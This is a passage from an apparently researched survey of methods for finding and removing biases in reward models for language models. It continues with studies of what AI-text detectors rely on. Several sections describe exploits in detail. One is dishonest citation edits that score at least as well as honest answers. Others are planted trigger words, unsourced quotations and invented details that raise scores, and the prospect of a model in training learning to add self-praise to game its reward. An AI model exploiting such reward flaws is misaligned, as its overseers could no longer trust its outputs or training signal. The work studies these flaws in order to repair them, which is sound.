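Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds failures but does not explain them. In one example, the prompt asks for help with a financial crime, and both responses in the dataset provide it. The generated variant refuses, in text full of misspellings and stray capitals. It scored −1.2, while the original responses scored 3.3 and 2.1. The strange spelling may have lowered the score, or the reward model may have learned from pairs like this one to prefer any response that helps. Correcting the spelling and rescoring the refusal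 would distinguish between these explanations, which call for different fixes.

### Features that ordinary inputs rarely activate

Activations can provide evidence about the cause of a flip. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied four reward models, mainly on pairs from Anthropic's dataset that they had judged correctly. It used three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o paraphrased the words with the largest gradients, for up to 15 rounds or until the verdict flipped.
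- A fixed sentence warned readers about the better response, and another praised the worse one.
- A trigger word reversed the preferences of one model, which other researchers had deliberately trained to respond to it.

The paraphrases flipped between 31% and 53% of the correct verdicts, and the added sentences flipped between 27% and 76%. These rates probably overstate the weakness. Two of the models, from the developer Skywork, were right on only 62% and 64% of the original pairs, so many of their correct verdicts may have been close to guesses. If each round of paraphrasing had an independent 3.5% chance of flipping a verdict, 15 rounds would flip 41% of verdicts, matching the rate for one of these models. The added sentences may also change the right answer, since a person might reasonably think less of a response that includes a statement that it is unreliable.

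The study then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the reward models' activations and compared flipped pairs with the originals. Many SAE features that were rarely active on the original responses became strongly active on the altered ones. For one Skywork model, a small classifier could tell paraphrased pairs from originals 94.6% of the time using the SAE features, but only 50.9% using the raw activations. The SAE cannot add information, so it probably helps because it picks out features token by token before averaging over the response, whereas averaging raw activations lets opposite values cancel.

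Like the chess notation in the earlier example, such features can affect few ordinary verdicts, so they point to a weakness rather than a criterion the reward models regularly use. A feature also has to be active on ordinary responses to predict much about them. This counts against the interpretation in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which is that the reward models rely too heavily on "predictive yet brittle" features like those Ilyas and colleagues described.

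This argument assumes that the rare features caused the flips, but they could be a by-product of the editing. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, so it had partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. It would be better to compare paraphrases that flipped the verdict with those that did not.

The study also tested causation directly by suppressing the 200 features whose activity had risen most, and compared this with suppressing 200 random ones. These are the results for the model with the planted trigger:

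| Change | Correct verdicts flipped | Flips reversed, selected features | Flips reversed, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 30.7% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Added sentences | 26.6% | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Planted trigger | 92.5% | 95.1% | 14.1% |

The selected features clearly matter for the trigger and, to a lesser extent, for the added sentences. For paraphrases, suppressing them did no better than suppressing random features, so the experiment gives no reason to think they caused those flips. Suppressing them also spoiled about 15% of the verdicts on unaltered pairs in the paraphrase test.

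A weakness that only rare responses trigger can become important later, because the responses a reward model judges change during training. For example, people rarely end an answer by declaring it helpful and safe. But if such a declaration raises the score, a language model in training may learn to add it, and it will no longer be rare.

### A reward with a known formula

Some rewards are ordinary programs, so researchers can check a diagnosis against the true rule. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, tested such a reward for a language model that answers questions by searching a collection of passages and citing them. The reward is

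1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c − 0.04t − 0.80v − 0.55h − 0.004ℓ.

Here a measures the quality of the answer, g how well the evidence supports it, and c whether the output meets the required format. The penalties are for searching (t), invalid actions (v), suspicious behaviour (h) and length (ℓ). The term h is the average of seven yes-or-no warnings, one of which is for citing a passage that the model never retrieved. That warning alone therefore subtracts only 0.55/7, or about 0.08 points.

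Liu and colleagues edited records of the model's work in three ways. They deleted all the searches but kept the answer, replaced a citation with one to a passage that doesn't exist, or replaced it with one to a real passage that the model had not retrieved. Because a program made the edits to structured records, it could leave everything else as it was, avoiding the unintended changes that RATE has to correct for.

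An edit succeeded if the dishonest version scored at least as well as the original. On 593 questions, the first two edits never succeeded, so the true success rate of each is below 0.5% with 95% confidence (the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for n independent tests with no successes). The third edit succeeded on 4.3% of questions when the program chose the replacement passage by its word overlap with the question and answer, and on 6.7% when the program tried up to eight passages and kept the one with the highest reward.

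The formula explains these successes, because the new citation sometimes raised the other terms by more than the 0.08 points lost to the warning. The largest gain was 0.81. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty of 1.2 for citing a passage the model had not retrieved, the success rate fell to zero. With a penalty half that size, it was 3.2%. The added penalty also worked on records from four language models, where the original reward had failed on 11% to 20% of questions in the worst case.

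A reward with more penalties did worse than this single repair, failing on 3.4% of questions. One of its extra penalties subtracted 0.8 points for citing a passage that was not on the annotators' list of supporting evidence. In one case, the original answer incurred this penalty and the edit with the dishonest citation avoided it. The edit's advantage was 0.81 under the original reward. The new penalty of 1.2 lowered it to −0.39, but avoiding the 0.8 penalty raised it to 0.41. Adding a penalty can therefore make a dishonest edit more attractive if the honest original incurs the penalty and the edit avoids it.

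Liu and colleagues then trained one language model with the original reward and another with the repaired one. The new penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 attempts during training, so the original weakness could rarely have affected ordinary verdicts. In later tests, both models very rarely cited passages they had not retrieved, and the model trained with the repaired reward did so no less often. Its citations were about two percentage points more precise, but 18 penalties seem too few to explain much of this difference. With only one training run for each reward, the difference could also come from variation between runs.

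## Can a reward model's biases be found and named automatically?

The citation reward was easy to diagnose because it had a written formula, so anyone could see which terms an edit had changed. A learned reward model has no such formula, so when token searches and REFORM find responses that it scores strangely, a person still has to guess why. Several newer methods have a language model write the guess in plain words, and most then edit responses to test it.

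### A search over descriptions

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for features that a reward model likes and people would not. They call such a feature an attribute, which is a short description together with a yes-or-no test of whether a text fits it. For each attribute A they collect pairs of responses that should differ only in A, and measure two things:

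R(A) = average of [ r(x, response with A) − r(x, response without A) ]

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the response with A, counting ties as half

A is a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below one half. The judge, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for people, so the search cannot find a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. If both the reward model and the judge favored padding, J(A) would be above one half and the search would discard it. Language-model judges do have biases of their own. Most earlier studies tested only biases that researchers had listed in advance, so *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for unknown ones.

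The search works as follows:

1. Wang and colleagues write 20 topics, such as "User asks for a how-to guide for a common everyday task", and a language model turns each into many prompts.
2. Six open language models of different sizes answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. It sees the scores reversed, so it believes that it is describing what makes answers bad. Its instructions do not mention reward models, because it might then list biases it had read about.
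4. GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, adds each attribute to existing answers, which gives estimates of R(A) and J(A).
5. The method drops weak candidates, gives priority to those that no other candidate beats on both measures, and asks a language model for four variations of each survivor.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat for five rounds, for a total of 320 attributes per topic. The method then tests the remaining attributes on new prompts and with two more rewriters from other companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Finally, a person removes duplicates and any attributes people would not mind.

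Wang and colleagues save money by comparing each rewrite with the original answer, whereas RATE compares two rewrites. Their R(A) therefore includes the effect of any tidying by the rewriter. They tell the rewriters not to correct mistakes, and the general effect of rewriting seems small. When they added seven kinds of formatting to answers to a broad mix of prompts, only bold type raised the score.

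### Ten out of seventeen

They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which was then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It produced 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics. On prompts that no earlier step had used, 10 of the 17 passed statistical tests for both R(A) and J(A). The table shows six of the candidates, with results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku and Grok in that order:

| Attribute and topic | R(A) | J(A) | Answers that already had it | Passed |
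|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words (political opinions) | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.0% | Yes |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source (made-up events) | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | 1.6% | Yes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed (conspiracy theories) | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | 6.0% | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence (conspiracy theories) | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | 16.5% | Yes |
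| "Hope this helps!" at the end (Python questions) | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.0% | No |
| Long paragraphs instead of short lines (TikTok ideas) | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | 29.7% | No |

Using three rewriters was clearly worthwhile, because with GPT-5 mini alone the preference for long paragraphs would have looked like the largest bias. GPT-5 mini also gave the largest R(A) for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. Of the three, the search had used only GPT-5 mini, so it had probably selected some attributes because of the particular way GPT-5 mini adds them.

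The test required R(A) and J(A) each to hold up with at least two rewriters, but it could have been stricter by requiring the same two for both. Encouragement to gather evidence passed even though only GPT-5 mini met both conditions. Claude Haiku's edits raised the score by 2.08, but the judge slightly preferred them too. Grok's edits did not raise the score, and the judge disfavored them. The reward model and the judge both favored Claude Haiku's edits over Grok's, which one would not expect from a simple bias. The same happened with a second attribute, describing mistakes that lead to people getting caught, so these two results are less secure than the other eight.

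### From spelling errors to triple spaces

The oddest result began with a typo in one of the sampled answers, which led the language model to propose spelling errors as an attribute. Over the next three rounds it changed as follows:

| Round | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
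| 2 | Unneeded extra spaces in the text | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Words separated by triple spaces | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized spelling errors and doubled words, so a search based only on its scores would probably have abandoned this line. The line survived selection partly because the filter on R(A) never removes more than 40% of the candidates in a round. Doubled words also had a J(A) of zero, which no candidate can beat, so no candidate could beat them on both measures.

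Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The extra spaces clearly raised the average score in 11 topics, lowered it in seven, and had no clear effect in two. The largest rise was 2.4 points, for conspiracy theories, and the largest fall was 3.7 points, for workplace emails. The average change over the 20 topics was less than 0.1 points, so a test on a broad mix of prompts would have missed the effect. These results support searching one topic at a time, and they mean that "prefers triple spaces" is a poor description of the reward model in general.

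One possible explanation is that strange spacing makes any text harder for the reward model to process and pulls the text's score towards the middle. This would raise the scores of weak answers and lower those of good ones. Comparing each answer's change in score with its original score would test this.

None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so the preference for them hardly affects ordinary verdicts. Seven of the ten confirmed attributes occurred in at most 6% of sampled answers. Wang and colleagues accept that a language model in training may never learn some of these biases, because it would be so unlikely to write text with those attributes.

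### When the name is too narrow

Wang and colleagues suspected that the preference for unsourced quotations was part of a broader one, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand, covering specific invented details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.5 points, about twice as much as adding a quotation did, although the judge preferred the result in only 16% of pairs. They had told the rewriters not to turn refusals into answers, so the gain should not come from answering a question that the original declined.

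They warn that a description from the search may describe only a special case of a more general bias, or something that tends to accompany it. The finding about quotations was true, but training a reward model to ignore quotations would leave most of the problem in place. They therefore recommend that a person read the attributes and the pairs of responses at the end.

Chatbots invent details, so this bias is more likely to matter in training than the one involving triple spaces. A difference of 2.5 points multiplies the odds of the invented version by about 12, using the earlier formula for the effect of training with β = 1. Wang and colleagues speculate that such preferences help explain why training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

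The published examples suggest another bias that may be even broader, a preference for refusals with something added after them. Many of the original answers are bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." One rewrite adds a fake quotation, another adds advice to see a mental health professional, and a third adds common mistakes that get people caught. The search counted these as three biases, but they may all reflect the same preference. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would show how much of each effect is specific to its content.

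### Can the search find a planted bias?

Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a reward model to see whether the search would find them. They chose three attributes that a program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings, and using lists. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge. When a response had the attribute, they added b points to its score from the reward model and subtracted b points from its score from the judge. They also added random noise to both scores.

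The language model in step 3 often proposed the planted attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bias. This may not show that it can find biases from the scores. If the scores contain almost no information about the attribute, a correct proposal must come from somewhere else, and a language model might propose headings, lists and "Sure" without seeing any scores. Wang and colleagues also infer that the step does not only propose attributes that separate high scores from low ones. The test covered only step 3, not the whole search.

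Step 3 did best when some answers had the attribute and others did not. It cannot detect a feature that no answer contains, so the later rounds have to supply rare features such as triple spaces. In a comparison with 320 attributes per run, five rounds found stronger and more varied biases than three, and three did better than one, but each version ran only once.

### Training a model to explain verdicts

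An older approach starts from a fixed list of attributes instead of an open-ended search. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) uses 15, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o makes the preferred response worse or the rejected response better, and the method records how often the verdict flips. On a dataset about harmful requests, one of three reward models stood out for its sensitivity to harmfulness, and it was the only one that had trained on that dataset. In one of the surprising results, a refusal to help with betting on dog fights scored higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful.

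The flip rate depends on both the attribute and how far apart the two scores were at the start. Jiang and colleagues found flips for both responses in 69% and 80% of comparisons on two datasets with short responses, but in only 33% on one with long responses. A fixed list of attributes will also miss any bias that nobody has thought of.

He and colleagues try to combine open-ended explanations with something quicker than a new search each time. Their RewardExplainer is a language model that reads two responses and proposes reasons why a particular reward model preferred one of them. Training it takes four steps:

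1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 verdicts, and a smaller language model learns to imitate them.
2. The smaller model proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs.
3. Another language model adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation succeeds if both scores move in the predicted direction.
4. The smaller model trains on the results, learning to prefer explanations that succeeded over ones that failed.

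The table shows how often explanations succeeded on new pairs. The smaller model had four billion parameters. GPT-4o chose the three attributes from the fixed list that seemed most relevant to each pair.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer before step 4 | RewardExplainer after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
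| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, making a small model better at this task than GPT-4o. But more than half of the explanations still fail. The standard is also low, because only the direction of each change counts. If edits moved the scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would succeed, slightly more than the fixed list achieved.

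Some edits probably raise the score for reasons other than the proposed behaviour. In one published example, the proposed behaviour was asking the user which type of wave they meant. The editor put this question in place of an irrelevant one about whether the moon has water waves, and the score rose from −4.2 to −1.7. The increase may have come from adding the new question or from removing the old one. Scoring a version with the old question deleted and nothing added would separate the two effects.

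### Repairing what has a name

He and colleagues then used the explanations to find biases. They took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model's preference for that pair differed from people's. A language model grouped the remaining explanations. For RM-Mistral-7B, this gave six biases: padding, prestigious wording, repeating the user's details, straying into neighbouring topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. The last two may both be special cases of a preference for sounding like an expert, though they seem to conflict.

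For the repair, GPT-4o inserted one of the biases into the rejected response of an ordinary training pair, and a second call to GPT-4o checked that the chosen response was still better. The reward model then trained on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, another copy trained on ordinary pairs only, with the same total number. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models prefer good responses to ones with misleading appeal:

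| Reward model | Training pairs | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 1,622 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1,550 | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | 1,056 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The control, which used only ordinary pairs, produced between 60% and 71% of each improvement. For Skywork, the strongest of the three at the start, naming the biases added only 0.4 points. The targeted pairs had a clearer advantage on a second benchmark of judging biases, where FsfairX rose from 62.6 to 70.4 with them and to 65.1 with the control. Scores on a test of general judging ability changed by less than two points.

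It is also unclear whether the repair fixed the biases it targeted. For RM-Mistral-7B, using the targeted pairs led to a lower score than using ordinary pairs on the benchmark's category for surface tricks (83.3 against 86.4), although padding and prestigious wording seem to belong in that category. The score on broken reasoning was higher (84.3 against 79.3). Testing the repaired model again by adding and removing each named behaviour would be a more direct check than a benchmark.

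### Fitting a rubric

OpenAI's ARGO tries to describe a reward model as a whole and does not edit responses at all. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, train a language model to write a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. A second language model then compares pairs of responses by following the rubric. If the reward model prefers the first response with probability p and the judge with the rubric prefers it with probability q, the loss for that pair is

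p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The loss is zero when the two probabilities, p and q, are equal. For p = 0.9, it is about 0.04 if q is 0.8 and 0.37 if q is 0.5. Reinforcement learning gradually favours rubrics with a low average loss.

Sodhi and colleagues applied the method to two reward models for chat. One was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric rewarded accepting the user's premise, answering confidently, and giving concrete results such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The other was trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies, and its rubric favoured short, direct answers and penalised invented specifics. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so not all of the contrast comes from their preferences.

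For the ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model reached about 76% agreement, while rubrics fitted directly to the users' choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices. Agreement of 76% still leaves about a quarter of the verdicts unexplained, and not all of that agreement comes from the rubric, because a language model without one would also agree with the reward model on many pairs.

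The more basic difficulty is that a rubric can match an overseer's verdicts without identifying what the overseer relies on. A judge using a rubric that says to accept correct answers would agree with the toy overseer on 95% of ordinary answers, even though the toy overseer relies only on polish. ARGO's rubrics are therefore better treated as hypotheses, which edits like those of Wang and colleagues could then test. A rubric does have the advantage of ranking criteria by importance. A list of separate biases would not easily show that a reward model puts concrete results ahead of accuracy.

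Sodhi and colleagues give another example from a reward model for web pages. Its rubric put content and layout ahead of working controls, and it scored a page with broken buttons higher because the page looked better. The people who supplied the training data had compared pages by appearance, so the model's scores reflected what they had asked for. The sensible repair here is to add a second reward for whether the page works.

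### Looking inside a preference model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a way to find candidate biases without relying on a language model to propose them. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) examined a reward model with about seven billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. They trained SAEs with 32,000 features on each of six layers. They then used a gradient-based approximation to select the 300 features with the largest estimated effects on the score, and measured each feature's true effect by deleting it.

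Some of the influential features looked like shortcuts. The reward model penalised web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know", and rewarded responses that told the user "You're right" and admitted to being wrong. It gave an unrelated fact about Paris a higher score than an honest "I don't know". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer also raised its score. Deleting the relevant features usually reduced these effects but did not remove them. Some features with convincing names, such as those for famous people and films, did not lead to successful edits.

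A reader of the post asked whether SAEs were necessary, since one could instead read high-scoring responses, notice that they are often longer or contain "thank you", and edit some responses to check. The reader said this is how AI companies already discover strong biases, such as the preference for length. Riggs replied that SAE features can also show what else an edit changes. For example, shortening a response may remove punctuation that the reward model also scores.

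Another reader's word counts gave the objection some support. When only one response in a training pair contained "https://", that response was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times. A reward model with no other information would minimize the usual training loss by subtracting log(940/199), or about 1.6 points, for a web address. Counting would have exposed this shortcut. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, which would justify a penalty of only 0.3 points. Deleting the corresponding SAE feature raised one response's score by 1.2 points, but this probably exaggerates the typical penalty because Riggs had looked at the examples with the largest effects.

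The first step of the search by Wang and colleagues is essentially a language model reading high-scoring answers, and in their only comparison, five rounds of search did better than one. Reading can reveal only features that occur in ordinary answers, but these are also the features that can affect ordinary verdicts. So reading followed by careful edits may do nearly as well as a more elaborate search for finding out what a reward model normally relies on. The search has a clearer advantage for rare features such as triple spaces. Wang and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find undesirable features that raise the reward, but report that this was less fruitful.

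### Which biases can be removed?

Once a bias has a name, it may be possible to remove it without retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models, including the one that Wang and colleagues had searched. To remove a preference about length, they take the average final-layer activation for long correct answers and subtract the average for short correct answers to the same questions. They scale the result to a direction p of length 1 and delete it from every activation h, just as researchers delete a probe's direction to test whether a network uses it. The reward model computes its score from this layer as w·h + b, so the deletion changes the score to

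w·h − (p·h)(w·p) + b = [w − (w·p) p]·h + b.

Deleting the direction is therefore the same as changing the final weights so that it no longer affects the reward. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits these weights directly and chooses which attributes to correct for each new dataset. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs, while the model is in use. Both methods start from a list of attributes, which an automatic search could help supply.

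Deletion worked best for simple biases. An older reward model preferred long answers, and deleting its direction for length reduced the correlation between its scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and deleting a direction for uncertainty reduced this penalty. Deleting the directions for length, uncertainty and answer position together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

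Deleting a whole direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred confidence level correlated with whether the answer was correct. Deletion raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one that Wang and colleagues searched. Removing only half of the component along the direction left the second model's correlation at 0.35. That model had evidently been using some of the deleted information well.

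The same problem was worse for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Deleting a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. That makes sense if users' suggestions are often right, because agreement with the user is then some evidence that an answer is correct.

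The other bias that Fein and colleagues considered too complex for this method concerns writing style. They measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a group of others, which indicates how typical it is of that model's writing. This measure was weakly correlated with the scores from all five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues expect this bias to be hard to remove because style is hard to separate from content and its effect on the score can vary by prompt.

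## What do AI-text detectors rely on, and could flipping changes show it?

A reward model that favours one language model's writing style is biased, but an AI-text detector has little besides style to judge by. This makes it harder to say which of the features it uses are shortcuts. For example, a formal tone may be more common in machine-written essays, but a student who writes formally has done nothing wrong.

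### Two kinds of detector, and the cost of a mistake

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The basic statistic is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity counts as evidence of machine authorship. Refinements such as Fast-DetectGPT compare the text's probability with what the model would expect at each point, so that an easily predicted topic does not look suspicious in itself.

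The other main kind, a classifier trained on labelled human and machine texts, can also learn traces of how someone gathered the texts.

A wrong verdict can lead to an accusation of cheating. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. The figure was twice as high for Black teenagers as for white and Latino ones. Plagiarism software can show the accused person the copied source, but a detector provides no such evidence.

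Even a detector with a low error rate can make many false accusations. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, reports a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026). Suppose 500 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 400 machine-written essays and 95 human-written ones, so about one accusation in five is false.

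### A detector rebuilt from readable features

Dugan and colleagues rebuilt a neural detector from features with plain descriptions:

1. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, as a detector. The training data, from a collection called COLING, had about 610,000 texts by people and 41 language models.
2. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the detector's activations at four layers, with 16,384 features per layer, and recorded the highest activation of each feature in each text.
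3. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, looked at snippets that activated a feature to different degrees and described the feature in at most 20 words.
4. Gemini then used the description alone to guess how active the feature was in 50 texts. The feature stayed only if the rank correlation between the guesses and the truth was at least 0.7.
5. A logistic regression learned to add up the remaining features, with a penalty that set most of their weights to zero.

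The table shows how many machine-written texts each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones. The last three columns show results on test sets that differ from the training data. RAID is a separate public benchmark.

| Detector | COLING, like the training data | COLING, second test | COLING, final test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tuned detector | 98.9% | 77.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
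| Rebuilt from the original's features | 96.7% | 67.9% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Built from features of Gemma before fine-tuning | 81.4% | 92.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Counts of punctuation, parts of speech and so on | 36.2% | 45.3% | 33.6% | 43.6% |

The rebuilt detector roughly matched the original on F1, a score that combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and it did better on RAID (93.2% against 89.3%). But when false accusations had to be rare, the share of machine-written texts it caught was up to ten percentage points lower. Decision trees, which can combine features in ways a weighted sum cannot, closed most of the remaining gap, so the original may rely on combinations that the rebuilt version leaves out. The feature list fully describes how the rebuilt detector classifies texts, but it is only indirect evidence about the original.

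Fine-tuning also seems to have made the detector worse on unfamiliar texts, since features from the language model without fine-tuning did much better on them. Dugan and colleagues suggest that language models already represent something like "AI text" after ordinary training.

To test the descriptions, they had Gemini rewrite 1,000 texts from each of two collections, removing one feature at a time. They compared the resulting change in score with the effect of switching the feature off inside the detector. For the rebuilt detector, the rank correlation between the two was 0.62 on COLING and 0.80 on a collection of peer reviews. This means that features with larger predicted effects tended to have larger measured ones, but it doesn't show that the sizes agreed. They also measured whether the rewrites changed other features, which few of the studies described so far have done. On peer reviews,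 the target feature moved by 0.74 on a normalised scale and the others by 0.14. On COLING, the figures were 0.63 and 0.27, so the edits there isolated the target feature much less well.

### "Thorough" reviews and square brackets

The peer reviews came from two AI conferences and were suspiciously easy to classify. Every detector trained on them, even the one that counts stylistic features, caught at least 99.7% of the machine-written reviews while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. Dugan and colleagues therefore looked at which features the rebuilt detectors used. In the table, a positive effect pushes the verdict towards "machine":

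| Feature | Average effect on the score | Human reviews with it | Machine reviews with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "thorough" | +0.99 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Double colon after a bold heading | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket of a list | +0.61 | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |

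Many of the most predictive features were specific words or bits of formatting like these. The square bracket may reflect how someone stored the generated reviews rather than how a language model writes. But it is unlikely to cause many false accusations, because only seven human reviews contained it. "Thorough" is a greater danger to human reviewers, because it multiplies the detector's odds of a machine verdict by about 2.7 and thousands of people had used it. Starting a sentence with "I" cuts those odds by a factor of 2.5, so a reviewer who never does so is more likely to be flagged.

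Other researchers have recommended removing all formatting features from detectors. Dugan and colleagues disagree, arguing that a quirk that appears in machine text across many contexts is fair evidence, and that the people responsible for a detector should decide case by case. They also warn that many feature descriptions are too broad. In an informal check, about half the features they examined had nearly perfect descriptions, while the other half responded to only some of the text their descriptions covered. An auditor who trusts an overly broad description could remove the wrong thing.

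In the earlier *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) used the same language model, Gemma, without turning it into a detector. They trained decision trees on its SAE features to separate human from machine text. Some features helped distinguish the two across many subjects and generators, including ones they interpreted as needless complexity, assertive claims and repetition. Others helped in only one domain, such as a feature for speculative links in Reddit posts. Two features that each identified one family of language models were very sensitive to sentence length.

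Kuznetsov and colleagues interpreted a feature by strengthening it while Gemma generated text and asking GPT-4o what had changed. This helps establish what the feature represents in Gemma, but it cannot show that a school's detector, which is a different network, relies on needless complexity.

### High scores, many false accusations

Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on 30 measurable properties of a text, such as its number of paragraphs and the variety of its grammar, and used SHAP to estimate how much each property contributed to the verdicts. They used COLING and a second collection, PAN, which contains essays, news and fiction. The variety of parts of speech mattered most on PAN, while the number of paragraphs mattered most on COLING, followed by how far a standard program could compress the text. The classifiers also performed poorly on the collection they weren't trained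 on. One type trained on PAN had an F1 of 96.9% on PAN and 67.2% on COLING.

The best classifier scored an F1 of 81% on COLING but wrongly flagged 74% of the human-written texts. Of the 10,000 test texts, it correctly flagged 6,141 machine-written ones and missed 139. It also flagged 2,753 human-written texts and cleared 967. The F1 was still 81% because most of the texts were machine-written. A detector that flagged every text would have scored 77%.

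Half of the wrongly flagged human texts had only one paragraph, as did at least half of the correctly flagged machine texts. The human texts that the classifier cleared had a median of 17 paragraphs and were also longer, averaging 421 words against 221. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to rely on formatting, and that short texts give it too little evidence. But short texts tend to have fewer paragraphs, so either property could have caused the false flags. Adding paragraph breaks to the same texts would show which one did, because it would change the number of paragraphs without changing the length.

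An attribution does not predict what such an edit would do. *NOTAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), an explainable detector, lets users subtract a feature's contribution from the score, but its interface warns that the result is not the score the detector would give without that feature. The subtraction can mislead, for example, when either of two features is enough to get a text flagged.

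### A rewriting test from 2023

Researchers have studied detectors with edits for longer than they have with SAEs. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

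The two groups differ in age, topic and much else. In an early counterfactual diagnosis, Liang and colleagues tested whether word choice was responsible. They asked ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average flag rate fell to 11.8% while perplexity rose. They then asked it to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and their flag rate rose to 56.7%.

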